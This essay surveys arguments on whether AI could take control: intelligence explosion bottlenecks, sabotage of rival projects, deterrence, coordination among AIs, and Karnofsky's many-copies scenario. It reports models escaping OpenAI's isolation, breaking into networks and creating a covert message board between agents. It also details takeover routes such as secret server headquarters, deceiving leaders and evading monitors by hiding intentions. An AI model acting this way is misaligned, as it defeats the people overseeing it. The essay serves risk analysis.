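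Programming is unusually easy to learn from text because the code on the internet is the work itself. For most other tasks, the internet contains only descriptions and advice. A model that has read a lot about the card game Dominion can write convincing strategy tips and still play badly. Reed says "there is no Github for closing a Series B", or for negotiating with the Houthis. (GitHub is a website where programmers share code, and a Series B is a round of investment in a start-up.) Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples.

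He doubts that simulations could fill the gap. An AI that had designed a better politician would need a way to tell that it was better, and a test written in the data centre might reward the wrong thing. This already happens in programming, where the human maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that an automatic grader accepts. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Some information also doesn't exist until people act, such as how customers will respond to a product that no one has offered them yet.

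An AI might overcome these limits by learning very quickly once it was out in the world, as humans do when they start a new job. Reed is sceptical, because he thinks researchers would need a wide range of real problems to find out which learning method works best.

This is the weakest part of Reed's case. AI companies already serve a very large number of customers, who bring their models a wide range of real problems. People also learn to negotiate from a few dozen negotiations, which shows that a brain can learn this way without first practising on everything. Language models not built for robotics can already do some simulated robot tasks, which is some evidence that skills transfer. But they still often fail, and Reed would presumably expect them to need practice to improve.

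If Reed is right, an explosion would first produce an AI that is brilliant at programming but has little experience of politics, war or business. It would have to gain that experience among people who might notice what it was doing. Reed does not think superintelligence is impossible, and he expects the world to look very different in 50 years. But hacking is much closer to programming than politics is, so the AI's programming skill might transfer well to hacking, one of the most dangerous abilities it could have.

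### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally against the step from intelligence to power. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects, but over decades, as people build products, learn to use them and reorganise their work. An AI's power depends on what people let it do, and many limits on that power lie outside the system. A model can't give itself permission to run a power station by improving its own code. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore don't expect recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, and they think people can keep control of AI systems even without ensuring that the systems share human aims.

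They also make two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both abilities would be very useful in a takeover.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objects that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nobody gained anything from making the most accurate forecasts possible, so it would be a strange coincidence if people had reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that he has misunderstood them. By human ability they mean what people can do with their tools, including AI, and they think a well-trained team with good data can already forecast nearly as accurately as is possible. This may be true of elections, but it is less reassuring in a conflict with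 an AI, because people would need to know that the AI tools they relied on were trustworthy.

Slow adoption also protects people less from attackers than from job loss. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in May 2026 that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps defenders more than attackers, and on how well society prepares.

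Their framework also offers little guidance on what would happen if an intelligence explosion produced a superintelligence. As *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) notes, their account of how people and AI will divide the work does not apply to "superintelligent" AI, a concept they regard as incoherent as people usually define it. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. When they wrote this in September 2025, they thought researchers were nowhere close to achieving that. Since then, METR has found that AI is substantially speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes their caveat more important, although people still direct that research.

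### Killing everyone and controlling everyone

In 2025, RAND researchers led by Michael Vermeer tested a different claim, that AI could cause human extinction. As Vermeer describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team started with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to find one. They asked only whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would want to, and they did not count catastrophes that left survivors.

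They concluded that some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of diseases could come closer to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would leave people somewhere to live, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would make the whole planet uninhabitable if an AI could arrange to produce them without anyone stopping it.

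According to Vermeer, an AI could cause human extinction only if it aimed to, controlled the physical systems involved, could win human help and hide what it was doing, and could keep operating after society collapsed. His team thought this would be immensely hard but not impossible.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects to this scepticism, noting that many leading AI researchers have warned of extinction. It also criticises RAND for discouraging a pause in AI development. RAND's study examined only three known threats, so it can't rule out a method that nobody has thought of.

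The study tests for human extinction, which is the wrong test of whether an AI could take control. An AI could govern the world with everyone still alive, and it would not need to survive without people, because they could keep the power stations running for it. If a few thousand people survived on remote islands, humanity would not be extinct, but the survivors would control very little. Conversely, an AI that destroyed itself along with civilisation would control nothing. Two of Vermeer's requirements, control of physical systems and human help won in secret, also apply to many takeovers.

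### What a few hundred conquistadors did

History offers some evidence on whether a small group can overpower a much larger one. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that small forces have sometimes conquered large regions quickly, even though they had a tiny share of the world's resources and their technology was better but not overwhelmingly so. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque took Malacca, a port on the main sea route between India and China, in 1511 with little more than a thousand men.

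Critics reply that these conquests owed much to local allies and disease. Cortés besieged the Aztec capital with fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Smallpox had already killed a large part of the city's population. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war. Disease explains less about Afonso, because Europe and Asia already shared most of their diseases, but he captured ports rather than empires, and he failed to take Aden in 1513.

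Choosing three famous victories also makes conquest look easier than it was. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four survived.

The role of allies makes the precedents less impressive as examples of what a few people can do alone, but it makes them more relevant to AI in one way. A new AI would also have very little physical force of its own, and it might gain some by offering one group of people help against another. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to join Cortés, and they could not have known how the next century would go.

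However, the conquistadors were no more intelligent than the people they conquered. They had steel, horses, ships and a generation's experience of conquest in the Caribbean. Their victories therefore support Grace's view that power comes from accumulated knowledge. They do not show that intelligence alone would be enough to gain power, and a new AI would lack equipment like theirs.

### Faster code and faster proofs

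Current AI systems test the bottleneck arguments more directly, because they have made some kinds of mental work much faster. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

For example, suppose that programmers spend 36% of their time on each release writing code and the rest on other work, such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, releases become 30% more frequent. Even if coding took no time, they would become only 56% more frequent. The other 64% of the work would limit how often releases come out until AI could do that too.

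This is good evidence that speeding up one part of a job doesn't necessarily speed up the whole job. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which could presumably also review and test the code. The low number of downloads would be harder for a superintelligence to fix, because people have only so much time to try new software.

In mathematics, by contrast, researchers need little besides thought, and AI systems solved several famous open problems in 2026, including the Navier–Stokes problem. A proof doesn't need customers or a factory, and a computer can check it. These results fit Grace's exception for problems that depend on the best available mind, and Amodei's view that the returns to intelligence vary by field.

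The routes to power vary in the same way. Finding a flaw in a program or a weakness in an encryption method is much like mathematics, because an AI can work on it inside a data centre and often test the answer in seconds. The other routes depend on people or factories, so an AI that improved very quickly would probably gain power over computers long before it gained power over anything else.

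## Could governments, rival developers or other AI systems stop it?

An AI that gained power over computers first would still need people to run power stations, make chips and replace broken machines, so people would have ways to fight back. Governments and developers could also act sooner, by preventing or interrupting the explosion. The system would be weaker at that stage, but drastic action would be harder to justify because nobody would yet have proof of what it might do.

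### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that major powers would sabotage a rival's attempt to build a superintelligence before it succeeded. If the rival kept control of the superintelligence, the rival could dominate everyone else, and if the rival lost control, the AI might. A government that expected sabotage would have little reason to start such a project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which a country that launches a nuclear attack can expect to be destroyed in return.

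The saboteurs would first spy on the project to find out what to attack. They could then get insiders to tamper with the training data, or hack the training process so that the finished model performed badly. If this failed, they could openly attack the data centre's cooling systems or nearby power plants, and then fire missiles at the data centre itself. A project could do little to protect itself. Nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground could take three to five times as long, which would give rivals extra years to sabotage the construction.

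Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI research without any human involvement. In their example, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each work at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times as fast, it would fit a decade of AI development into a year. They consider loss of control "highly likely and the default" if anyone starts such a process at full speed, but they offer no calculation to support this. They also fear that officials would accept a risk of 10% or more to avoid losing to a rival. The physicist Arthur Compton, by contrast, would accept at most a three in a million chance that the first atomic test would set the atmosphere on fire.

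Sabotage can prevent an explosion only if someone notices the project in time. Satellite photos of a data centre can't show whether its chips are serving customers or running AI systems that do research. A rival that noticed two months late would face a system four times as capable as at the start if capability doubled every month, and about 400 times as capable if it doubled every week. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make their data centres more transparent to one another, but they list surveillance of rival projects among the problems with no clean technical solution.

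It is also unclear when states should attack. Companies automate their research gradually, without an unmistakable event like a missile launch. A project with a few human supervisors might be almost as fast as a fully autonomous one. States would attack harmless projects if they set the threshold too low, and attack too late if they set it too high. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain in advance how they would respond to each step, though they admit that defining the thresholds is an unsolved problem.

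The most serious criticism is that bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that missiles are probably unnecessary, because quieter methods would work, and that putting data centres far from cities would limit deaths from a strike. But quiet sabotage is a weaker deterrent, because it gives a government no reason to cancel its next training run if it doesn't know that a rival ruined the last one.

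Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers. Nuclear history gives mixed support for this. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran continued its nuclear programme. The United States seriously considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Threats of sabotage are probably least credible between major powers, which are also the countries most likely to start an intelligence explosion.

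MAIM could discourage people from starting an intelligence explosion, but it would be much less useful against an AI that had escaped. A missile could stop a system that was still in one data centre, but no single strike would stop an AI that had copied itself to computers in twenty countries, including the attacker's own.

### Can developers halt their own systems?

The company running an AI could stop it much faster than a foreign government could. OpenAI has had to work on stopping its own models since July 2026, when, during a test of their hacking ability, they got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of the company's research network and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also turned an internal service for software packages into a message board that let supposedly isolated agents communicate.

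OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company has since reorganised its safeguards. The fullest account is *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. OpenAI doesn't yet trust training alone to make its models behave, so during research it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains its most advanced models without internet access, behind three layers of barriers, and has teams of its strongest models look for ways through them. This is a demanding test as long as those models report what they find.

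The safeguards have failed once since July. On 20 September an agent working on a research question found a gap in the network filters and used it to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the agent continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

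OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the company can now stop a research job within 35 seconds of deciding to. Each time a job requests more output from a model, the Control Room system checks whether the job still has permission to run. The delay arises because the system briefly stores permissions instead of looking them up afresh for each check. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the models stop by default. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) reports that the system covers all research jobs that use the most advanced models, while OpenAI's public services have separate emergency controls.

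This is a large improvement on two and a half hours. An AI that thought 100 times as fast as a person could do about an hour of human thinking in 35 seconds, but more than ten days of it in two and a half hours. However, the 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitoring system decides to intervene. OpenAI considers a model easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat while reasoning, so a model that didn't write down such intentions could delay that decision. Control Room also can't stop a copy of the model running on someone else's computers.

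A model is less isolated once OpenAI's staff start using it for their daily work. It can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages, its source code and parts of its infrastructure. OpenAI still monitors everything the model does, but relies more on the model behaving well. An intelligence explosion would make isolation harder, because a company would want its best AI systems to have access to the code they were improving.

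A company could also stop by choice, though it would lose some of its lead over rivals. With monthly doublings, a three-month lead gives an 8-fold advantage, and a 12-day pause would reduce that to about 6-fold. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with other companies, as Siddiqui reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Competitors that agree to slow down together may break competition law, and TechSpot reports that calls from Altman and Amodei for slower development have helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

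Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that countries would keep to voluntary pauses. Armed forces want some of the dangerous abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a pause, and each country would suspect the others of continuing in secret. OpenAI says it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, but governments would need to check that everyone was complying with any agreement.

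Governments can't yet count on hearing about incidents promptly. An OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June 2026, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September. A three-month delay would be far too long in an explosion that lasted a year or less. The Hugging Face break-in also happened before anyone outside could intervene, and the US Senate has since opened an investigation into it.

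### Would nuclear retaliation deter an AI?

If the AI escaped and began to take over, governments could threaten to use nuclear weapons against it. Between states, this threat works because a country hit by a nuclear attack can still launch a second strike in return. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* sets out the conditions a second strike must meet to deter an attacker, and how the attacker could undermine each one.

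| Condition | How an attacker could undermine it | If the attacker is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders are able and willing to retaliate | Kill the leaders, or attack a country whose leaders won't retaliate | It could also deceive the leaders about who attacked them |
| Enough weapons survive the first strike | Destroy the missiles and submarines | The condition holds until the AI can find or disable nearly all of them |
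| Retaliation causes losses that matter to the attacker | Build shelters or missile defences, or not care about the losses | The condition holds while the AI needs hardware that people can find and destroy |

An AI has no citizens to protect, so threatening to destroy cities might not deter it. Early in a takeover, however, it would depend on the human economy for chips and electricity. A nuclear war would destroy much of that economy, so a newly escaped AI would have a strong reason to avoid one. That reason would weaken as the AI acquired its own factories and robots, or hid its computers where nobody would think to bomb.

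A government might also hesitate to carry out its threat to retaliate. The AI's computers could be in the government's own cities or in an ally's, and its owners might insist that it was harmless. If the AI gained power gradually, by giving officials good advice and accepting more authority, it might never launch an attack that would prompt retaliation.

Weapons are hard to eliminate completely, which gives some protection against an AI that attacked openly. If a country had 200 warheads and the AI had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, it would have only a 13% chance of destroying them all. At 99.9% per warhead, the chance would rise to 82%. A single weakness that affected every weapon would be more useful to the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues describe possible technologies that would reveal submarines, find every mobile missile launcher or confuse commanders with fabricated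 evidence.

In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. If governments keep to this agreement, an AI can't refuse to carry out a retaliatory strike, but it could still mislead the people who decide.

Deterrence also requires the AI to prefer the status quo to a failed attempt. Suppose it values success at 100, failure at 0 and continued cooperation with people at C. It would then attempt a takeover if its chance of success, p, satisfied

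p × 100 > C

If a failed takeover is worth nothing to the AI and cooperating is worth 30% as much as a successful one, it needs more than a 30% chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile. If it expects people to delete or retrain it soon, cooperating might be worth only 1% as much, and a 2% chance would be enough. Threatening to destroy it adds little if it expects to lose everything anyway, so treating a cooperative AI better might deter it more than building extra missiles would.

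### Why the United States didn't use its nuclear monopoly

The United States may have had a decisive advantage from 1945 to 1949, but it did not use it. Some senior officers favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could catch up, but the idea never got beyond a planning exercise. Dwight Eisenhower said of such a war that there weren't enough bulldozers "to scrape the bodies off the streets".

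Stalin rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for an international nuclear agency, because the United States and its allies could have outvoted the Soviet Union. Under the plan, no permanent member of the United Nations Security Council could have vetoed penalties for breaking the rules.

The American nuclear monopoly of the late 1940s shows that an actor may leave a large advantage unused, but it is less certain that this advantage was decisive. The United States had only about nine atomic bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Europe. American leaders may have held back partly because they weren't sure of winning.

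Bostrom suspects that worries about gambling, traitors and bloodshed would restrain a single unified AI less than they restrain people. *Superintelligent takeover*, a summary of his argument in the magazine Dialogue Review, explains that a country will rarely risk all its territory to gain another 10%. But an AI might value each additional resource as much as the last, in which case it would accept any gamble with slightly better than even odds. A superintelligence might also find a way to disarm its opponents without killing anyone.

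All this depends on the AI's goals and design. An AI that wanted only a modest amount of computing power would have no reason to risk trying to take over the world. One made up of millions of separately trained agents might split into factions. Disarming every opponent without bloodshed would also take weapons far better than any that exist, so an AI would first have to use its intelligence to acquire them.

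Restraint is also harder when an advantage won't last. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* argues that an actor willing to dominate others would take the first workable opportunity, because waiting lets competitors catch up. American leaders knew the Soviet Union was building a bomb and still didn't attack, but an AI with a three-month lead would have far less time to hesitate.

### Would defences improve as fast as attacks?

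Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected in July 2025 that the race ending of the *AI 2027* scenario, in which the AI uses biological weapons, gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argued that a world that had cured cancer and ageing by 2029, as the scenario imagines, would also have better protection against disease. Daniel Kokotajlo republished the essay with his own comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025).

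Buterin's example is airborne disease. He estimates that better ventilation and filters could cut transmission by a factor of 4, telling people immediately when they are infected by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18. Someone with measles infects about 15 people on average in a population without immunity, so the measures would reduce that number to about 0.8 and the outbreak would die out. An engineered disease could spread more easily than measles, but sensors that identified unfamiliar viruses in the air would make it harder to spread one secretly.

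Buterin is also optimistic about defending against hacking. He expects that an AI only the attacker had would find many software flaws at first, but that once developers had similar tools, they could find the flaws before release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also says that AI now gives defenders an advantage, but calls it "potentially temporary". Against a very persuasive AI, Buterin proposes that people use a loyal AI running on their own devices, which could point out the persuader's tricks even if it were slightly less intelligent.

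Buterin argues that these defences could deter an AI in a comfortable position by making an attack more likely to fail, at least partly. They wouldn't guarantee a human victory, and they would work only if the attacker didn't control every country's physical security, couldn't hack all the defences at once and hadn't persuaded people that they needed no protection. He therefore considers it dangerous to build one dominant AI and hope that it stays friendly, because nobody else could then resist it.

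Kokotajlo agrees with much of this, including that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in his scenario. He mainly replies that people would have no trustworthy AI to build the defences. In *AI 2027* the leading American and Chinese AIs are both working against humans, and he imagines that their companies have bought or outcompeted the other AI companies by then. The AIs could fund many impressive safety projects and quietly neglect the few that would stop them.

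Tom Davidson suggested that a company's employees could check for this by asking human experts and the AI separately for the 50 most promising defences, and treating an obvious omission from the AI's list as a warning. Kokotajlo doubted that the employees would agree on what the omission meant. He pointed out that outside experts could also list ways for OpenAI to limit its own power, but few people would conclude that the company was malicious because it hadn't adopted them. After another commenter objected, he accepted that the check could work if the whole company distrusted its AI, but in his scenario the company's leaders trust it.

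The two also disagree about what the defences need to achieve. A country with secure computers and clean air might survive the first attack, but Kokotajlo argues that it would then face an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies. He thinks even a friendly AI six months behind would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the leader and at least one had an AI that people could trust, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would put a company more than three months behind. Davidson replies that factories and robots would take years to build.

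Buterin's case is strongest against a takeover that depends on one sudden attack, such as a pandemic or a worldwide hack, and weaker against an AI that already runs the armed forces and most of the economy. But some of his defences don't need a superintelligence. People could install better air filters now, before any AI had a reason to stop them.

### Would other AIs take humanity's side?

If several companies had superintelligent AIs, one that attacked humanity might have to fight the others. Holden Karnofsky doubts that this would save people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he argues that a balance of power among AIs is no help if they share an interest in removing humans from power and are willing to cooperate. The outcome would then depend on the combined strength of all the AIs compared with that of humans.

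He also expects warning signs to be less useful than people hope. Before a revolution, most people don't attack the government on their own because they would fail. Once they see that enough others will join in, many do so within a short time. AIs might similarly behave well for years and start to cooperate against humans only when they expected to win. A few minor incidents wouldn't necessarily persuade the world to stop using AI.

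In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Davidson objected that an AI could cooperate with humans as easily as with other AIs, by exposing the others' plot in exchange for a reward. Humans have a reason to keep their promises because they want to preserve their courts and contracts, whereas plotters who are breaking the law have little reason to trust one another. Another commenter imagined three hostile AIs that could each expect to get a third of the world. If humans offered one of them 80% of all future resources for defeating the other two, it would do better by accepting.

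Lukas Finnveden, a co-author of *AI-enabled coups*, answered that humans were unlikely to make such an offer credibly, and that giving away most of the future would be a great loss in itself. A less ambitious AI might accept much less. But if the AIs were far more intelligent than people and accused one another, people might be unable to tell which one was honest. Someone else doubted that people could enforce any deal with a superintelligence once it no longer needed them.

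The chance of betrayal depends on how similar the AIs are. If ten AIs each had an independent 10% chance of exposing a plot, the plot would have a 35% chance of staying secret. Copies of one model would probably all make the same choice, so the plot's chance of staying secret could be close to 90%. If companies train their models in similar ways on similar data, having many AIs might give less protection than having the same number of independent ones.

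### An AI's fear of its own successors

An AI may have reason to fear other AIs, especially ones it builds itself. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2018) uses economic theory to argue that this fear could keep an AI from seeking power. His example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips and would turn the whole world into paperclips if it could.

Gans begins with a "jungle" economy, in which the strong can take everything from the weak. The paperclip AI starts with no strength and has to spend resources to gain some. Let f(s) be the resources held by people of strength s, and c(s) the cost of reaching that strength. Becoming slightly stronger is worthwhile if

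f(s) > c′(s)

where c′(s) is the cost of the next small increase in strength. If that increase costs 5 units and lets the AI seize 8, for example, it gains 3. If this holds at every level, the AI keeps going until it owns everything, provided that it can afford each step along the way. So far the model supports the usual fear of a takeover.

Gans then changes how the AI improves, and the result is reversed:

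1. An AI can improve only by building specialised AIs with goals of their own.
2. To become powerful, the paperclip AI therefore has to build an AI that specialises in gaining power.
3. The new AI would be stronger than its maker, would have a different goal and would want more resources than its maker has.
4. It would take its maker's resources and use them to gain more power, leaving nothing for paperclips.
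5. The paperclip AI foresees this and doesn't build it.

People worry about losing control of a powerful AI for the same reasons. The paperclip AI would still build AIs that did only research, since these couldn't take anything from it. Without power, it would have to trade for its metal, and its existence would make nobody worse off.

The first step of Gans's argument is the weakest, because an AI doesn't have to create a rival if it can improve itself without changing its goal or can run more copies of itself. Gans accepts that a takeover would then be possible again, and leaves open whether an AI could keep its goal while improving itself.

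A superintelligence might also be better than people at controlling what it builds. It could tell the new AI to gather resources, hand them over and then switch itself off. Gans replies that the new AI could never be completely sure that its job was done. It might therefore keep gathering power, since it couldn't switch itself back on if it was wrong. This is a real difficulty, but Gans doesn't prove that a superintelligence couldn't solve it.

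The paperclip AI might build a power-seeking AI even if the chance of it staying loyal were small. Suppose the paperclip AI could make a million paperclips by trading, or a trillion if it built a power-seeking AI that stayed loyal. If it cared only about the expected number of paperclips, it would take the gamble whenever the chance of loyalty was above one in a million. Gans avoids this problem by assuming that the new AI is certain to be disloyal. Gans also rules out alliances, so the model can't show whether several AIs would join forces against people.

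Humans might also build a power-seeking AI themselves. An army that trained an AI to win wars would give it the skills that the paperclip AI judged too risky to create.

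## Could AI take control without an intelligence explosion?

People could lose control to AI even if an intelligence explosion were impossible. Sytsma found that a country might reach economic dominance without one, and AI systems no cleverer than people might gain power over them. An explosion may therefore be neither necessary nor sufficient for AI to take control.

### Winning by number

Holden Karnofsky argues in a post on Cold Takes that AIs could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. He asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity, and he considers only whether those AIs could win. Each AI is limited to what a person working remotely can do. He compares them to a fast-growing population of skilled humans, about as large as ours, who live on another planet and try to bring down our civilisation using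 only the internet.

There could be so many AIs because training a system takes far more computing than running it. Once training ends, the same computers can run many copies. The number they could run for a year is

training operations / (operations per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky used illustrative figures similar to those in a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computing human-level AI would need. He assumed 10^30 operations for training and 10^14 operations per second to run each copy. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the computing used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and over 100 times the size of the US armed forces. But a tenfold error in either assumption would change the number of copies tenfold.

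Estimates from 2026 give far fewer copies. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that training a leading 2026 model, probably Claude Mythos 5, took 1.3 × 10^27 operations, about 770 times fewer than Karnofsky assumed. It also estimates that the model uses 1.3 trillion parameters (numbers learned in training) for each token, a piece of text averaging about three quarters of a word. Each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition (Epoch AI, *Is a compute crunch coming?*, 2026), so the model performs about 2.6 × 10^12 operations per token.

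The cost of running a copy then depends on how many tokens it needs to do a person's work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates this in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, which is about 380 words a minute, or roughly 8 tokens a second. The second uses METR's software tasks, on which GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, or 28 to 280 tokens for each second of the person's time.

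| Assumptions | Operations to train | Operations per second for one copy | Copies running for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's | 10^30 | 10^14 | 300 million |
| 2026 model, speed of human thought | 1.3 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^13 | 1.9 million |
| 2026 model, 100,000 tokens per hour of work | 1.3 × 10^27 | 7.2 × 10^13 | 570,000 |
| 2026 model, a million tokens per hour of work | 1.3 × 10^27 | 7.2 × 10^14 | 57,000 |

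Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power needed to run the AI falls within the 2026 range, so his total is higher mainly because he assumed a much larger training run. Even the 2026 totals may be too high, because chips generating text are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory.

Training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate they would reach 10^30 operations in about four years. But larger models take more computing to run. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects a 2028 model that takes about 15 times as much computing to train and 6 times as much to run, so the number of copies that could run would grow only about 2.5-fold.

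Companies also have more computers than they use for any one training run. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks that AI could already do, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. If OpenAI's capacity grew at that rate and its models need no more computing power to run, it could now deploy about 32 million, which is still less than 1% of the world's working-age population.

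Karnofsky regards his 300 million AI copies as a starting point. They could grow to billions by earning money to rent more computers and by doing research that lets the same chips run more copies. His argument therefore depends on a feedback loop that makes AIs more numerous, but not on superintelligence.

### Would millions of AIs act as an army?

AI systems can't yet do everything a remote worker can. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 15.8% of a set of freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept. The best agent completed only 2.5% when the test came out, so this limit may not last long. But in November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for employees.

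A large population of AI copies would also find it harder to keep a plot secret, unless all the copies made the same choice. A few copies could reduce this risk by planning alone, but they would then have to count on the others to join in later.

The AIs would also depend on computers that people run. Karnofsky accepts that if the plot became obvious, people could greatly reduce the number of AIs by attacking or shutting down the few places that house most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need a "headquarters", meaning property where they could run servers safely. Human allies could rent it in their own names, or the AIs could secretly use a company's servers while appearing to do its work. A headquarters might eventually have enough weapons and allies to make governments hesitate to attack it.

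An AI's headquarters could be fairly small. Epoch AI estimates that a cabinet of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running the open model Kimi K2.6 generates about 400,000 tokens a second when requests are short. That is enough for 48,000 copies to think at human speed. The long documents that agents often work with would reduce this roughly 40-fold, to 1,200 copies, so a million copies would need about 800 cabinets. At 140 kilowatts each, the cabinets would use as much electricity as about 90,000 American homes. People would notice such a site but might mistake it for an ordinary data centre.

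The companies that own the computers could also intervene. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so an AI plotting to take control might have to deceive the provider as well as the developer. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that leading developers don't use most of the world's AI computing power, so an escaped AI would have many other places to look for servers. Karnofsky doubts that people would be safe if they ran only a few AIs, because a single AI could break into some servers, copy itself and earn the money to rent more.

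Karnofsky's biggest assumption is that the AIs already share the aim of overthrowing humanity. He makes it openly, to separate ability from motive. But the AIs' strength also depends on it, since copies that worked for different customers might not be a single contender for power, as Grace observed. Karnofsky doesn't show that the AIs would be united, though he gives good reason to think that a united population of that size would be dangerous.

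This many human-level AIs might also set off an intelligence explosion. *Counting AGIs* estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of researchers have driven recent progress in AI. Even 57,000 copies, the lowest figure in the table, would probably speed up progress a great deal if they were as good as those researchers. The AIs might stay at human level if progress plateaued there, or if they lacked the chips for experiments. Otherwise, a world with millions of them might soon have an intelligence explosion.

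An intelligence explosion would make the number of AIs less important. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed with 6% of its computing power. Each copy could do almost a year's thinking in a week. People would have less time to discover a plot, and the AIs would need fewer computers to carry it out.

### Power before programming

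An AI might become good at gaining power before it becomes good at programming AI, which would reverse the order usually assumed. To start an intelligence explosion, an AI has to surpass human researchers at building AI, while to dominate the world it has to surpass the rest of humanity at getting what it wants.

An AI that was a mediocre AI researcher might still take control by finding a weakness in society's defences that no person would have thought of, or by excelling at another kind of engineering, such as building molecular machines. Another AI might be able to build a more intelligent successor but choose not to, because it couldn't make the successor share its goals. The paperclip AI in Gans's model refuses to build a power-seeking AI for the same reason.

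In 2017 AI systems could barely write programs, so there was little evidence about whether AI would first become able to automate AI research or to take over the world. The evidence since then favours the usual view that automating research would come first. AI has substantially sped up research at Anthropic, but no AI has shown that it could run a country or a supply chain. The threshold for automating research is also much lower. Epoch AI put the combined staff of the leading AI developers at around 10,000 in 2025, whereas an AI trying to take over the world would have to overcome governments and armies. Hacking is a possible exception, since AI systems have become very good at it while people still direct AI research.

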